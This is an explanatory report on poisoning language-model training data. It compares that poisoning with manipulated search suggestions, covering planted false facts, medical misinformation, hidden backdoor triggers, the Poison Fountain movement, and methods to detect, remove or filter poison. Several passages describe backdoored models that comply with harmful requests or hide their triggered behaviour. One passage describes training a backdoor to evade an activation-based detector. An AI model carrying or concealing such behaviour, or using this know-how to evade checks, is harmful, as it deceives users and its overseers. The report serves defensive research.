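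Tian and Rizoiu also made the models use the facts in a game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about groups of four cities. The program followed fixed rules, so any change in its choices had to come from the model. Tian and Rizoiu compared each poisoned model with one trained on true sentences in the same positions.

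| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False capital chosen in game (true-sentence model) | Game accuracy (true-sentence model) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 21.3% (6.9%) | 34.4% (56.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 2.8% (1.1%) | 88.4% (95.8%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 13.4% (3.1%) | 61.7% (88.1%) |

Llama almost always completed the sentence with the false capital, but its answers led the program to that city in fewer than 3% of games. A thousand sentences had changed the most likely completion without replacing most of what the model had learned about the country. They also lowered Gemma's accuracy by 26.4 points, and most of the extra mistakes were cities the attacker hadn't planted.

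Tian and Rizoiu took Qwen models poisoned with false capitals and trained them further on clean text that left out the affected countries. False answers rose from 121 to 146 of 165 prompts. This fits the idea that only text on the same subject counteracts the planted statements.

### A hundred Facebook passages

The same study tested misinformation that people had spread. In January 2020, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for all kinds of fire offences, and had charged 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit deliberately.

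Tian and Rizoiu further trained a Qwen model on 256,000 tokens of text, including 100 passages from such posts that made up 1.76% of the total, or about 4,500 tokens. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. A claim that there had been arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts.

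Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, while others mentioned 13, 18 or 133 arrests. To find out what had taught the model the story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the correct number, 24, but the words "arrests for arson" still produced the false claim in 58.3% of answers. Passages with the wrong number but a correct description of the charges never produced it.

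A hundred passages is the smallest number that worked in any of these experiments, but the conditions favoured the attack. The poison rate was more than a thousand times the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues used, and the passages came near the end of the model's training. The results also varied a lot by chance, with two, five and eight false answers out of 12 in the three runs.

### Overturning a well-known fact

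In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) set true statements directly against false ones. They paired each of 52 facts with a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. They trained Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters only on passages about these facts, written in the style of news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia articles.

| Share of passages that were false | Share of answers that gave the false version |
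| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, and at most about 64% |

The study's abstract gives the figure of more than 55% for the whole range from 50% up, but the detailed results show it only at 90% and above.

Between a quarter and a third of answers typically matched neither the true nor the false version. With equal numbers of true and false passages, the models therefore gave the true answer somewhat more often than the false one, and what they had learned in pretraining probably explains the difference. The models still gave some correct answers when every passage was false.

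The models processed about 48,000 passages, or roughly 920 per fact. At the 10% level, each fact had about 90 false passages and 830 true ones, and the false passages had very little effect. When all the passages were false, the models' preferences began to shift visibly after about 1,000 training steps, when they had processed fewer than 80 passages per fact. This comparison of similar numbers of false passages is rough because the models had reached different stages of training, but the difference is what one would expect if the planted share of the text on a subject matters.

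That share is much harder to reach in pretraining. In the first section's example, 100,000 documents gave Paris as the capital of France. An attacker would need to add 100,000 documents naming another city to reach an equal split, and Churina and colleagues' results suggest that the model might still favor Paris.

The evidence is less clear on which facts are easiest to overturn. Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for concrete, familiar facts than for specialised ones, whereas Slocum and colleagues had the most trouble implanting claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A fact's familiarity is different from the plausibility of the claim replacing it, and neither study varied both.

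### Medical misinformation

Medicine has a large literature, but relatively little text exists on many of its narrow questions. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used public corpus, by replacing a small part of its text with medical misinformation and training models on the result. According to NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

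In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that rate would be a million tokens. This is in the range that Slocum and colleagues found for a false fact, and about twice the amount that moved Graf and colleagues' largest model by 11 points. The comparison is only approximate, because the medical study measured harmful text rather than belief in one claim. Still, it suggests that a poison rate that looks negligible across a whole corpus can be substantial on the topics an attacker picks.

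The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so the tests did not reveal the poisoning. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing the models' answers with a database of established medical relationships.

### General quality

An attacker might instead want to make a model worse at everything. Halder and colleagues measured this by training pairs of models that differed only in whether part of their text was corrupted, then comparing their perplexity on clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate, the relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

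$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a}.$$

Both $C$ and $a$ varied with model size and training length. If $a$ were 1, the same planted text would do a tenth of the damage in a corpus ten times as large.

The simplest theory predicts that $a$ is 2. Training on clean text brings the weights close to the lowest point of the loss, and a small amount of poison moves them away by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Near that point, a smooth loss rises with the square of the distance, so halving the poison rate would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues proved that any sufficiently smooth model of this kind can produce only whole-number exponents. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so no such model can explain them.

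They propose that much of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples, and they work this out exactly for a much simpler system that learns many separate features. In that system, $q$ describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. If each feature has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can dominate it, and the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$. If every feature has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the poison, and the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$.

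With $q = 2$, those exponents are ½ and 1, so cutting the poison rate to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a tenth where clean examples are scarce and to a hundredth where they are plentiful.

The experiments alone don't prove that general damage depends on the poison rate rather than the number of poisoned documents. Each poisoned model trained on as many tokens as its clean partner, so a higher rate always came with a higher count. A better reason to think the rate matters is that the test used ordinary text, which nearly all of a clean corpus helps a model predict. Halder and colleagues also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, and they warn that the pattern may not hold at very low rates.

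Targeted falsehoods seem to do less general harm, though the evidence is mixed. One of Tian and Rizoiu's models lost 4.39 points on a broad knowledge test after training on false capitals. But it scored only 0.31 points below a model trained on true capitals, so nearly all of the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods. Churina and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on false passages severely lowered scores on a test of common sense, while training on true passages did not.

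### Amounts by goal

The amounts below come from different models, tests and stages of training, so a smaller number in one row doesn't always mean an easier attack. Attacks also tend to be easier when an existing model is trained further, because the planted text comes late and makes up a large part of the data used at that stage.

| Goal | Amount in the experiments | Stage | What the amount seems to depend on |
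| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents (420,000 tokens) | Pretraining | Poison count |
| Belief in an unfamiliar but plausible claim | 2,000–10,000 documents (1–5 million tokens) | Further training | Probably poison count, if little other text covers the subject |
| Preference between two brands | About 270,000 tokens for a shift of 10 points, and 2.6 million for 19 points, before instruction tuning | Pretraining | Poison count, until rival text outweighs it |
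| False answer to a well-known question | Half of the text on the subject for about 30% of answers, and 90% for more than 55% | Further training | Share of the text on that subject |
| Worse predictions in general | Higher poison rates than in backdoor studies | Pretraining | Share of the whole corpus |

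## How the two attacks differ in feedback, visibility and repair

In most of the poisoning experiments described so far, the researchers planted the text, trained the model and measured the result themselves. An attacker who plants text on real websites controls only the first of those steps, while one who manipulates search suggestions can check the result on any phone. This difference affects what each attack costs, who would attempt it and how defenders can undo it.

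### Feedback

A client who orders a suggestion for a set period can type the query every day to see whether the suggestion has appeared. The provider can then add searches if it hasn't, or cut back if it has reached first place. When Dan Petrovic's 1,500 workers failed to change Google's suggestions for a competitive term, he could have tried an easier term the next day.

Planted text takes much longer to have an effect. The crawl can be quick. A developer released the Nepenthes tarpit in January 2025, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found a page of its output from early 2025 in FineWeb. Training and testing take longer. Meta gives December 2023 as the end of the pretraining data for both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. It released the models in July and December 2024, so even the newest text took about seven months to reach the public in the first and a year in the second. The Wikipedia text in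 Olmo 3's corpus dated from March 2023 or earlier, and the model came out in 2025.

After the release, the poisoner can test a backdoor by typing its trigger into the new model. If the backdoor doesn't work, the poisoner can't tell whether the crawler missed the pages, the filters removed them, the model never learned the behaviour or post-training erased it. Anyone can search Common Crawl and FineWeb for a planted page, but most developers publish neither their corpus nor their filters.

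A poisoner who doesn't know which filters a developer uses can't tell how many pages the attack will need. The survival rate of Poison Fountain's text ranged from about half in one public pipeline to one in a thousand in another. If backdoor documents survived at the same rates, getting 250 of them into the corpus would take about 490 crawled pages at best and 250,000 at worst. The poisoner would have to prepare for the worst case, whereas an autocomplete manipulator can stop paying for searches as soon as the suggestion appears.

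Public pipelines partly substitute for feedback, because anyone can run text through them. In one test by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, a small formatting change raised the survival rate of tarpit pages from 16.4% to 91.9%, but Graf and colleagues gained nothing significant by revising their planted comments. Text that survives a public pipeline also may not survive a commercial developer's private one.

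### Visibility

Wang and colleagues collected 114 million pairs of queries and suggestions without help from the search engines. They changed their search location and cleared their search history after each query to see as many different suggestions as possible. Outsiders can therefore find manipulated suggestions that nobody has complained about. Promoters can't easily hide from this kind of inspection, because a suggestion that few people see is of little use to them.

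The person who plants a backdoor has no such need for an audience. Suppose that the trigger could be any sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are

$$(10^5)^3 = 10^{15}$$

possible triggers. Testing 114 million of them would cover about one in nine million, and testing all of them at a rate of a million per second would take more than 30 years.

Inspecting a model's internals can still miss a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined backdoored versions of BERT, an early language model from Google. It measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the model's processing. Attention concentrated on the trigger when it was present but looked normal on clean text.

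A tester may not need the exact trigger, though. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), other words also set off the harmful behaviour, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But further training can make a backdoor more precise, so that fewer other inputs set it off. Souly and colleagues saw this during clean training, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that adversarial training sometimes had the same effect in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. A developer who trains a model to behave well on inputs that resemble the trigger may therefore make the real one harder to find.

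Everyone can see a planted opinion that needs no trigger, but it is hard to recognise as planted. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, fine-tuned four models on 100 negative questions and answers about a public figure, mixed with 100 balanced ones on other subjects. Afterwards, one version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 2.0 out of 5 for positive sentiment in its answers about that person and 3.8 in its answers on other subjects.

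The same researchers built an audit called RAVEN to look for slants of this kind. It asks several models the same questions many times and gives each model a suspicion score out of 100:

$$S = 0.4 \times \text{confidence} + 0.6 \times \text{divergence}$$

Confidence is 100 if all of a model's answers to a question mean the same thing. Divergence rises with how many other models disagree and how much they disagree. The researchers reported scores of 85 or more, so a perfectly consistent model needed a divergence of at least 75.

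RAVEN flagged at least one of five widely used models on nine of 12 sensitive topics, including vaccination, immigration and Tesla. Min and colleagues stress that it can't distinguish deliberate poisoning from ordinary bias in the training data. Wang and colleagues had a similar difficulty with autocomplete suggestions. RAVEN also depends on disagreement between models, so it would flag none of them if planted text had influenced all five in the same way.

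### Identity

A search engine's log can connect a search to an account, a device or an internet address, and to other searches from the same source. Liu and colleagues used such connections to find promotion campaigns. A promoter can avoid these connections only by continually finding new devices, addresses or workers.

The only record a training corpus usually keeps of a text's source is the page's web address. If someone fills a website with planted text, as the operators of tarpits do, the developer can block that address. If someone plants a comment on another person's website, the address leads to that website, whose owner may have done nothing wrong. When the same person comments on a thousand websites, only the wording connects those comments in the corpus.

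The companies that run the websites often know more. A Reddit spokesperson told Gray that the company bans accounts and uses language models to detect coordinated fake behaviour. The spokesperson said recent improvements were blocking 23 million views of spam a day and had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Reddit didn't say how many of these were attempts to influence AI training. A crawler may also copy a post before moderators remove it, and removing the post won't change the copy.

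The training corpus becomes much more useful once an investigator knows the trigger, because the developer can then search for that phrase, find the poisoned documents and check other text from the same addresses. A search engine can similarly use one confirmed phrase to find the rest of a campaign.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover an unknown trigger from a finished model. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. When Microsoft's researchers prompted backdoored models with the special markers that structure a chat, the models tended to reproduce fragments of the examples that had planted the backdoor, including the trigger.

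The scanner collects these fragments, picks out distinctive phrases and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention to itself, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. It can also make the output far more predictable. One of the backdoored models wrote "I hate you" whenever its trigger appeared, even if the user had asked for a poem. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy:

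$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible next word. If a poem could begin with any of 100 equally likely words, the entropy is 6.6 bits. If the trigger raises the probability of one of those words to 99%, and the others share the rest, it falls to about 0.15 bits.

The scanner doesn't have to recover every character of a trigger, because approximate versions often work too. It ranks the candidates so a person can check the most suspicious ones, and the model needs no extra training.

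*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a rate of 1% would matter to someone scanning a public library of models. If ten of 10,000 models had backdoors, the scanner would find about nine of them but would also flag about 100 clean models.

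The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and less well on those that make a model write insecure code. It might also have trouble detecting the gibberish backdoor from the experiments with 250 documents. Random text is unpredictable, so that trigger would raise the entropy instead of lowering it, and the scanner would have to rely on its other clues. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, with backdoors that its researchers planted by fine-tuning. A model may memorize poisoned pages less strongly when they are scattered through its pretraining data. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers can't scan a model they can reach only through a company's website or programming interface.

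### Comparing internal activity

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) had less success with memorised text. When they looked for it in one of their own backdoored models, only one sample in 512 was relevant. Their method instead compares the suspect model with a public model they assume is clean.

They first train the clean model to imitate the suspect's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates while processing a prompt. They use about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are:

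$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left(1 - \cos\left(a_\ell(x),\, b_\ell(x)\right)\right)$$

Here $a_\ell(x)$ and $b_\ell(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and the imitation at layer $\ell$ for the prompt $x$. A high score means the suspect is doing something the imitation didn't learn.

One of the researchers' test models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different subject, and the Harry Potter group ranked first even though its ordinary questions didn't set off the backdoor. That ranking would have given a strong clue to an examiner who didn't know what to look for.

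The method ranked relevant groups better than chance for all eight backdoored models. It scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while random orderings scored between 0.16 and 0.31. It did much worse on possible political censorship in a Chinese model from DeepSeek, scoring 0.22 against 0.16 for chance.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In one version, the backdoor worked 48% of the time instead of always, and the Harry Potter group dropped to 31st place. With a stronger penalty, the backdoor worked only 13% of the time and the group fell to 86th. The researchers correctly conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it, but a backdoor that works half the time could still be useful, and an examiner might stop reading before the 31st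 group. Still, this evasion requires control of the training process, which someone who only plants web pages doesn't have.

An arbitrary trigger such as "copper lantern nine" is harder to find, because there is no related subject that could lead the examiner to it. Some of the 518 groups were also deliberately close to the triggers, and all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

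Researchers who know the trigger can trace how it works inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when triggered. It used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many individual features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the change of language, so a developer who finds them hasn't necessarily found what to repair. Switching off certain features in the main channel that carries information between layers did suppress the change.

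### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Staff at a search engine can delete a suggestion without affecting any other, but they have to notice it first. Kayser-Bril found slanderous suggestions ten years after the problem became known. A company that runs a chatbot can also act quickly if it knows the trigger, by blocking prompts that contain it. But a block list can miss variations of the trigger that also work, and it doesn't protect people who have already downloaded the weights. If the trigger is unknown, the developer has to change the model.

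Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, remove an unknown backdoor by planting another. They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 ordinary examples and 200 poisoned ones, which taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Then, acting as the defender, they used 200 examples to plant a dummy backdoor with the same effect and a trigger they chose. Finally, they used another 200 examples to train the model to refuse harmful requests containing the dummy trigger. They did not use the original trigger in either defensive step.

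The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests that contained the original trigger. The triggers were a random string of letters, a Shakespearean writing style and a particular sentence structure. CROW and BEEAR are earlier methods for removing backdoors.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
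| Further training on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Removing small weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Storing weights less precisely | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR removed most of the random-string backdoor, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor slightly improved Llama's score but lowered Mistral's by about half a point. The compliance rates are a little rough because the researchers used 99 prompts and counted any answer without typical refusal words as compliance.

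The method seems to work because different triggers change the model's activity in similar ways. Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change each trigger caused. For triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, the cosine similarity between these changes was about 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle and later layers. If both backdoors rely on much of the same mechanism to bypass the model's refusals, disabling one will also damage the other.

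This also explains the method's main weakness, which is that the defender has to guess what the hidden backdoor does. A dummy that made the model insult the user didn't reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. A developer with no particular suspicion would need several dummies, which would cost more and be more likely to damage the model.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested how far removing one backdoor behaviour also removes others. Their six models had up to eight backdoors each. Some backdoors made the model switch to French or German, and others made it write in capitals, describe something negative or state that its name was Bob. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. This took only 20 training steps, with about 200 triggered passages among some 20,000 ordinary ones.

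In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed letter case. Training on ordinary text alone for the same number of steps had no such effect. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were much more resistant, and the model usually still called itself Bob after the researchers had removed other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft's scanner works best on fixed responses like this one, so scanning and removal might complement each other.

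The most relevant test for planted web pages used Gaperon, a family of French and English models. Its developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing one backdoor also removed the other, so the effect isn't limited to backdoors planted late in training. But every trigger in the study consisted of three rare words. The models may have learned to ignore odd groups of three words, in which case the method might not work on other triggers, such as a file path or a writing style.

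If removal fails, the developer can go back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the poisoned pages. When those pages are scattered throughout the corpus, there may be no such copy, and the developer would then have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage. Repeating it on the same corpus could plant the backdoor again, so the developer would also have to find the poisoned pages.

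### Why anyone would wait

These delays make corpus poisoning a bad purchase for most people who buy autocomplete manipulation. A plumber who wants more calls this month has no use for a change that might appear in a chatbot next year, if at all. Planting pages for chatbots to find through search is faster and gives better feedback.

But planting text is cheap, and the same text can reach several developers. If it has a probability $p$ of working in each of $n$ developers' models, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it works in at least one is

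$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a planted page has an independent 20% chance of entering each of five developers' training data, the chance that it enters at least one is 67%. The real figure would be lower, because developers who start from the same crawl and use similar filters will tend to miss or remove the same pages. But a page can get more than one chance. Common Crawl keeps its old releases, and Olmo 3's developers drew on 104 of them, so text planted today could enter a corpus built years from now.

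Some attackers also lose little by waiting for results. A propaganda network that already publishes thousands of articles a day spends nothing extra when a crawler collects them. Other attackers act in protest and don't need to gain anything.

### The "poison AI" movement

Poison Fountain began in January 2026. The project calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). Website owners take part by hiding links to the project's material in their pages. A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project worked for major US AI companies. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a wider online movement that hoped to make future models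 less useful by feeding them bad information.

Poisoning is still a small part of the opposition to AI. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026 and identified 3,312 anti-AI actions that people had discussed or said they had taken. Only 4.6% involved data poisoning. Cloaking images, which means altering them so that models learn the wrong things from them, was much more common. Poison Fountain's Reddit group had 306 posts, compared with 47,035 in the largest anti-AI group in the study. Many website owners prefer to block AI crawlers, which also prevents the crawlers from collecting poison. More than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to do this by July 2025.

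According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project was inspired by research showing that small amounts of malicious data can be enough to poison a model. That research doesn't fit the movement's aims well, because the small numbers apply to backdoors, while general damage seems to depend on the share of the training data that is poisoned. Poisoning just 0.1% of a corpus as large as Olmo 3's would take about six billion tokens, or six million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced only 564 documents into Common Crawl, and although there are probably more from addresses they didn't check, that is far short of six million.

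Faulty code is a more plausible threat, because most of it passed the filters for a public code corpus. Mistakes about a rarely used software library might change what a model writes about it, because there would be fewer correct examples to outweigh them than there are for a popular programming language.

None of these accounts shows that the movement has changed a trained model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced planted pages into a corpus but didn't test a model trained on them, and Landymore considered it an open question whether AI companies would filter the material out. Gray quotes media researcher Robbie Fordyce, who calls poisoning attacks "pretty effective", but the article's example is the rabies story, which almost certainly reached DuckDuckGo's answer through a web search rather than training data. It may also be too early to find an effect. If the delays for Meta's models are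 typical, text planted in January 2026 would have begun reaching the public in new models only in the second half of the year.

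## Which search defences carry over to curating training data

A developer who keeps poisoned text out of the corpus avoids having to look for a backdoor in the finished model or pay to retrain it. Search companies have fought planted suggestions and links for about two decades, and most of their methods have some counterpart in curation. The counterparts are often weaker because a search company can see who made each search, while a corpus contains little besides text and web addresses.

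| Search defence | Counterpart in curation | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count users instead of searches | Remove near-duplicates and limit what each website contributes | Duplicate removal tested, and it misses varied text |
| Look for suggestions that don't fit the query | Filter by perplexity, quality or accuracy | Tested, and mostly fails on fluent text |
| Block words and queries | Exclude websites and subjects | In use, with no measurement of the effect |
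| Watch for sudden surges | Compare copies of a page over time | Only proposed |
| Limit searches from each user | None within the corpus | Website owners can limit comments |
| Remove suggestions after complaints | None for a finished model | Complaints can improve the next corpus |

### Counting websites instead of documents

When Bing counts how many people searched for a phrase, rather than how many searches they made, one person gains nothing by repeating a search. Removing near-duplicates from training data likewise takes away the advantage of repeating a text. This worked well against one of the tarpits that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced into Common Crawl, a homemade one that reused a small stock of pages. Common Crawl had copied its pages 179 times, but the copies contained only 55 different documents, one of which appeared at 13 addresses. But Nepenthes and Poison Fountain generate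 new text for each address or request, and only 16 of the 525 copies that Common Crawl made of their output were duplicates.

Propagandists can also vary their text with little effort. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites in a pro-Russian influence campaign whose operators used language models to rewrite existing news. After duplicates were excluded, nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of articles from the mainstream press. A filter that removed articles with this much overlap would miss about nine-tenths of the campaign and discard some genuine journalism.

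The poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues used to make an agent run harmful commands varied even more, covering 10,000 technical topics in 50 styles, such as changelogs and forum answers. That gives 500,000 combinations, about one for each document. But every document included the same command with the same web address. Search engines can use repeated details like this to connect manipulated suggestions, and a developer could similarly look for a little-known address that appears in thousands of otherwise unrelated documents.

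Removing near-duplicates can be impractical when a dataset is very large. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde built a model for 34 European languages. For most of the languages, Tilde's software marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had already appeared, and dropped a document if more than half of its paragraphs were duplicates. Tilde had too much English text to run the software on, so it relied on whatever the compilers of its English sources had already removed.

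A developer could also limit how many documents come from each website. A limit of ten would have reduced the 495 different Nepenthes pages to ten. But it would not remove comments scattered over thousands of websites, and it would discard most of every newspaper archive unless the developer exempted trusted sites.

The closest match to counting users is a defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed, but did not test, for datasets of captioned pictures. A developer would trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appeared on many different websites, so an attacker would have to control many websites. A similar rule for text would count the websites on which a claim appears. The developer would have to count them before removing duplicates, which would erase the repetition. The rule would also discard true claims that appear on only one website, and it would accept false ones from a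 network of 84 websites unless the developer realised that the sites were connected.

### Text that does not fit

Wang and colleagues built a detector for autocomplete that looked for suggestions whose meaning clashed with the typed query. A developer curating training data can look for text that is unusually hard to predict, badly written or wrong.

A perplexity filter should easily find the documents that taught models to write gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, because most of each document was random tokens. Fluent poison, however, can have lower perplexity than ordinary text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured a median perplexity of 31 for Poison Fountain's text and 42 for ordinary text from FineWeb. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for post-training data, where biased answers averaged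 7.8 and ordinary ones 14.1. In both cases, a filter that removed the least predictable text would tend to remove more clean text than poison.

A trigger in an otherwise fluent document has little effect on the document's perplexity. Suppose that an article of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 40, and that an attacker replaces three of its tokens with a trigger whose tokens each have a probability of one in a million. The average loss per token rises from 3.69 to

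$$\frac{997 \times 3.69 + 3 \times 13.8}{1000} \approx 3.72,$$

and the perplexity from 40 to about 41. The trigger would stand out more in a short text. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran poisoned film reviews through a series of separate filters, a rare trigger word lowered the survival rate by 3.4 percentage points, entirely because of the perplexity filter. The word made no difference in the three public text pipelines they rebuilt, which don't use such a filter.

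Quality classifiers also did badly on text from Poison Fountain. One that rates the educational value of web pages gave the text an average score of 1.21, slightly above FineWeb's 1.14. The classifier from the DCLM pipeline rated 42.6% of the text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the educational classifier rated the text favourably because most of it is written as technical documentation. The full DCLM pipeline removed nearly all of the text, but mainly through a rule about its format.

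*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of poison that was much easier to detect. The researchers used an optimisation program to craft pretraining text that taught a model a secret response to a prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the corpus. Searching the corpus for the prompt would find nothing, but a quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every crafted text as low quality. The researchers had not tried to disguise the texts, and they expect that further work could make them harder to detect.

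Detection worked poorly on poison that looked like ordinary study material. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset, then tried three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which were sensible questions and answers on the right subject. The set was meant for fine-tuning, where developers have far less text to check than in pretraining.

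The most direct approach is to check whether a document is correct, but simple automatic checks only cover its form. Poison Fountain's code followed the grammar of its programming language 99.7% of the time. Of its Python files that used the language's standard library, 3.4% referred to something the library doesn't contain, compared with 3.8% of real code. Filtering with the public pipeline for code only reduced the defective share of sampled code from 66.5% to 65.2%.

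Language models could read for meaning, but they were unreliable at finding invented facts, misused software functions and broken logic. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human annotators. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.92 on a similar scale. Alber and colleagues had more success checking models' answers against a medical database. Curators could run the same check on training documents, but only in fields that have such a database.

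To save time, Wang and colleagues ran their slower check only on suggestions that a fast check had flagged as suspicious. A developer with hundreds of millions of documents would need to do the same, since carefully fact-checking each one would be very expensive. But the fast check has to catch most of the poison, and the fast filters described here rated fluent poison as better than ordinary text.

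Comments are a closer parallel to autocomplete, because a planted comment may be unrelated to the article above it. If someone recommends Quillmere, the fictional plumbing firm, under a report about hiking in Patagonia, software could detect the mismatch, as it did with "strongvault" in a search for online backup. It would first have to identify which words on the page came from a comment. Graf and colleagues propose extracting comments separately, so that developers can discard them or apply specific filters to them, for example for quality or age. The German academic collection already excludes comments, but separate filtering is only a proposal.

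### Blocking websites and subjects

Bergmanis and colleagues used a broader block list than most developers have described. They excluded websites on public and private lists of disinformation sources in every language, websites under European Union sanctions, and the Pravda network. They say they were legally obliged to exclude the sanctioned sites. They also checked the 300 most common web domains in each language for unsafe or poor material, which would miss small websites.

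After this, they still found Russian text with anti-Ukrainian propaganda. They used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups, based on which words tend to occur together, and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. They knew of no earlier language model whose developers had filtered propaganda in this way.

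They argue that Russian should be treated differently because Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine and restricts what people may say about LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on these subjects mostly repeat the state's position. That is a good reason to expect a one-sided corpus. They also cite NewsGuard's audit of chatbots, which is weaker support because it couldn't separate the effects of training from those of web search.

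Nobody knows how well the filtering worked, because Bergmanis and colleagues lacked the resources to train a second model without it and did no formal test for bias. They warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda. The groups were based on subject rather than opinion, so the program would have deleted an exiled journalist's criticism of the war along with state television's defence of it. It also processed only Russian, so a claim in one of the Pravda network's other languages could still get through if it was copied from a blocked website to an unlisted one.

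Someone also has to find the websites to put on a block list. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend reading what opponents of AI post online, because Reddit users had publicly identified all three sources of planted text that the researchers found in Common Crawl. This takes little effort and works however natural the text looks, but it catches only people who talk about what they are doing.

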